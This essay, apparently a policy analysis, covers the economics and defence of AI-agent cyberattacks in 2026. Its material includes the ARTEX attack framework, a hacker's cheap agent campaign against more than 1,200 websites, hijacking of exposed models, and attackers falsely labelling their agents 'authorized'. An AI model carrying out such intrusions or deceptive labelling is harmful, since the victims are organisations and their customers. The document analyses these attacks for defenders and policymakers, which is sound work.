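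The FBI's warning followed on 5 December and described largely automated attacks since at least October on organisations around the world, including governments and law enforcement. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) notes that the FBI did not name the agencies targeted, but that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

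None of these statements includes a number, so the size of the increase is unknown. Part of the increase could also come from better detection, because some frameworks leave recognisable traces. For example, the FBI says that attacks with ARTEX, the best-known framework, may include the word "artex" in file names.

*How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, describes a hacking campaign that the security researcher Snorre Fagerland observed after a Chinese-speaking hacker left an attack system exposed online. In about three weeks, the hacker's agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and succeeded at more than 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere. The instructions took up fewer than 100 Chinese characters. A successful break-in usually took around 23 hours of probing. Fagerland estimated that the whole campaign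 used about $5,000 worth of tokens, or $50 per successful break-in. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took, and Deere said it had no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information.

If the failed attempts took as long as the successful ones, the agents worked for about 27,600 hours. That is nearly 14 years of full-time work for one person, which few criminals could have paid people to do.

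#### Price or ability?

Even at ten times the token price, each successful break-in would have cost the hacker about $500, which is little for access to a large company like Deere, so the low price does not explain why the hacker could break in there. Price matters more for how many targets are worth attacking. The hacker spent about $4 per attempt and succeeded about one time in twelve, so a target was worth attacking if a break-in would bring in more than about $50. At ten times the price, attacking websites worth between $50 and $500 to a criminal would have lost money.

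Criminals probably also respond more strongly to token prices than firms do. An attacker doesn't need a person to check each result, since a failed break-in costs little more than the tokens. Tokens might therefore make up 90 per cent of the cost of an attack. If demand for finished attacks has an elasticity of 1.5, as in the bookkeeping example, the attacker's elasticity of demand for tokens is 1.35. The bookkeeping firm's is about 0.09 after the price cut. Criminals have other costs, such as selling what they steal and avoiding arrest, which would lower the attacker's elasticity.

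Better models must also explain a large part of the rise. In *The falling cost of a hack*, the security company Xint tested models on a critical flaw in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The best model from eight months earlier spent 25 hours and $350 without finding the flaw, while a newer model found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. Cheaper tokens alone would not explain this, since the older model failed even with a much larger budget. Xint sells automated security testing and chose the flaw, so its figures may not be typical. Anthropic also found, in its own analysis of misuse, that hackers no longer need to be among the most technically sophisticated to carry out every stage of an attack.

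The strongest models are still improving. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published on 1 December, responded to a new test result. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, two models had solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking exercise, which had no planted flaws.

But many of the autumn's attackers did not use the strongest models. *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (Vehent 2026) describes break-ins at seven South Korean financial institutions. The attackers ran ARTEX mainly on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the cheap open-weight model that was also popular on OpenRouter. They used old methods, such as changing the customer number in a request to see someone else's records, and a cheap model is good enough for these when the target hasn't fixed the flaw. Lawfare describes an earlier test in which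 the open-weight model Kimi 2.5 did about as well as leading closed models on structured hacking tasks but was worse at finding and exploiting new flaws.

The timing does not show whether ARTEX or lower token prices caused the rise in attacks, since ARTEX came out in July 2026, OpenAI's large price cuts began on 30 July, and the NCSC saw attacks rise from September. Some attackers don't pay for tokens at all. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an agent that takes over other people's AI models and uses them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency. Free attack software and capable open-weight models seem to have made the attacks possible, and low prices then seem to have made it worth trying thousands of targets.

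### Defending with the same tokens

If an attacker can find a flaw for $4, the software's developer can find it for no more than that. Suppose a firm has 50 systems connected to the internet, each with a 2 per cent chance of having a serious weakness. The chance that at least one system has a serious weakness is 64 per cent. If the firm finds nine in ten of these weaknesses through automated testing and fixes them, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. Even at $50 per system, one round of tests costs only $2,500.

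Large organisations already use AI to look for weaknesses in their own systems. *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* (Witts, 2026) reports that the British government uses frontier models for this. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, says that big technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update and that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, patched more than a thousand in a month.

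Cheaper tokens also make it cheaper to test agents. If an agent completes 300,000 realistic test tasks without a serious error, its developer can be about 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below one in 100,000. At 8 cents a task, the test costs $24,000. Showing that the rate is below one in ten million takes 30 million error-free tasks and $2.4 million, or $240,000 if tokens become 90 per cent cheaper. The developer also needs an automatic way to recognise a serious error, and the test tasks have to resemble the real work, including unusual cases such as an odd invoice.

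Once a software flaw is found, someone has to fix it without breaking anything else. An attacker who finds the flaw can use it at once and doesn't care if the attempt crashes the system. The newsletter profserious describes a patching crisis in open-source software, with too many flaws and too few people who have the authority and time to fix them. Much commercial software contains open-source parts, so delays in fixing them also affect paying customers.

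The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* argues that defenders cannot use AI the way attackers do. David Chismon, an NCSC technical chief, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defence is not yet mature enough to rely on.

The speed of the attacks also leaves less time for human review. Vehent cites cases recorded by Microsoft in which attackers gained privileged access to a company's cloud systems in under three hours. The FBI therefore advises firms to let software cancel stolen passwords and isolate affected machines automatically, and to have staff review these actions afterwards. This is probably sensible, but a false alarm could cut off a working system before anyone has checked the alarm.

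It is less clear how easily defenders can spot these attacks. The NCSC calls the current frameworks noisy and easy to detect. In the South Korean cases, however, Vehent found that no single request looked abnormal, because the traffic came from dozens of addresses and used the banks' own services as intended, so defenders had to notice the pattern across many requests. Vehent argues that an attacker's cost per target is collapsing while the cost of investigating each alert stays the same.

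### What governments and companies could do

Reid and colleagues recommend giving every running agent a persistent identifier linked to a named owner. After an accident, investigators could then see which agent acted and who was responsible, and a firm could cancel one agent's permissions without stopping the others. Criminals would not register their agents, and the FBI notes that attackers already use words such as "authorized" in the label their software sends to websites. On the open internet, identifiers would keep out attackers only if websites refused agents without valid ones, which would also exclude people with good reasons to stay anonymous. Identifiers are more useful inside organisations and between business partners.

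Incident reporting would fill the gap left by the NCSC and the FBI, which published no counts. Reports would need to include the number of tasks as well as the number of errors, since 1,000 errors a day in a hundred million tasks is the same error rate as ten in a million. But companies have reasons to keep incidents quiet, and some incidents are hard to recognise. Reid and colleagues describe harm that emerges from many individually reasonable actions by different agents, where nobody can point to a decisive step. A reporting rule would have to concentrate on serious harm, because the regulator, like everyone else, would have too few reviewers to handle every small error.

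Liability could change firms' decisions more than the price of tokens does. If an agent makes a serious error once in 100,000 tasks and each error does $1 million of damage, a firm liable for the damage has an expected cost of $10 per task, more than 100 times the 8 cents it spends on tokens. The firm would have good reason to pay for review or to keep agents away from that work. Hammond and colleagues list liability among the possible responses but say it is difficult to apply when no single system caused the harm. Small firms may also go bankrupt before they pay, and strict rules could delay uses that would have done more good than harm. Requiring firms to carry insurance would deal with the risk of bankruptcy if insurers can estimate the error rates.

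Usage limits work best when the seller controls the model. Vehent points out that AI companies have stopped many malicious campaigns by closing accounts. Part of the $5,000 campaign appears to have run on Claude Code, where Anthropic can do this. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on private or stolen machines has no account to close. Removing the attack software doesn't help much either. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026), which cites The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), ARTEX disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. By late November, a scan had found 8,427 exposed control panels for it, 90 per cent of which first appeared after the removal, although some belonged to legitimate testers. Websites can also set their own limits, such as how many customer records one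 login may open, and these apply whichever model the attacker uses.

A tax on tokens would reduce use, but not by much at realistic rates. If the whole market had the elasticity of 0.87 estimated from list prices, a tax that raised prices by 20 per cent would cut token use by about 15 per cent. At that elasticity, prices would have to rise 200-fold to offset a hundredfold rise in use. A 20 per cent price rise would add $10 to the $50 cost of a break-in, but it would also make testing and monitoring more expensive for defenders. People would find it harder to avoid a tax on computing power by running a model privately, but the tax would miss attackers who use other people's machines. The stronger argument for either tax is that the revenue could fund better defences.

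Spending on resilience has the broadest benefits, because it protects against human hackers as well as AI agents. The NCSC says that good basic security would prevent nearly everything it has seen. Its *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and calls for urgent investment. The main difficulty is who pays, because a small supplier with weak security puts its customers at risk too but gains only part of the benefit of fixing the problem. It will tend to spend too little unless governments set minimum standards or help with the cost. Basic security also doesn't stop a firm's own agent from paying a forged invoice with valid permissions. Backups and a waiting period before large payments would limit the damage from both attacks and mistakes.
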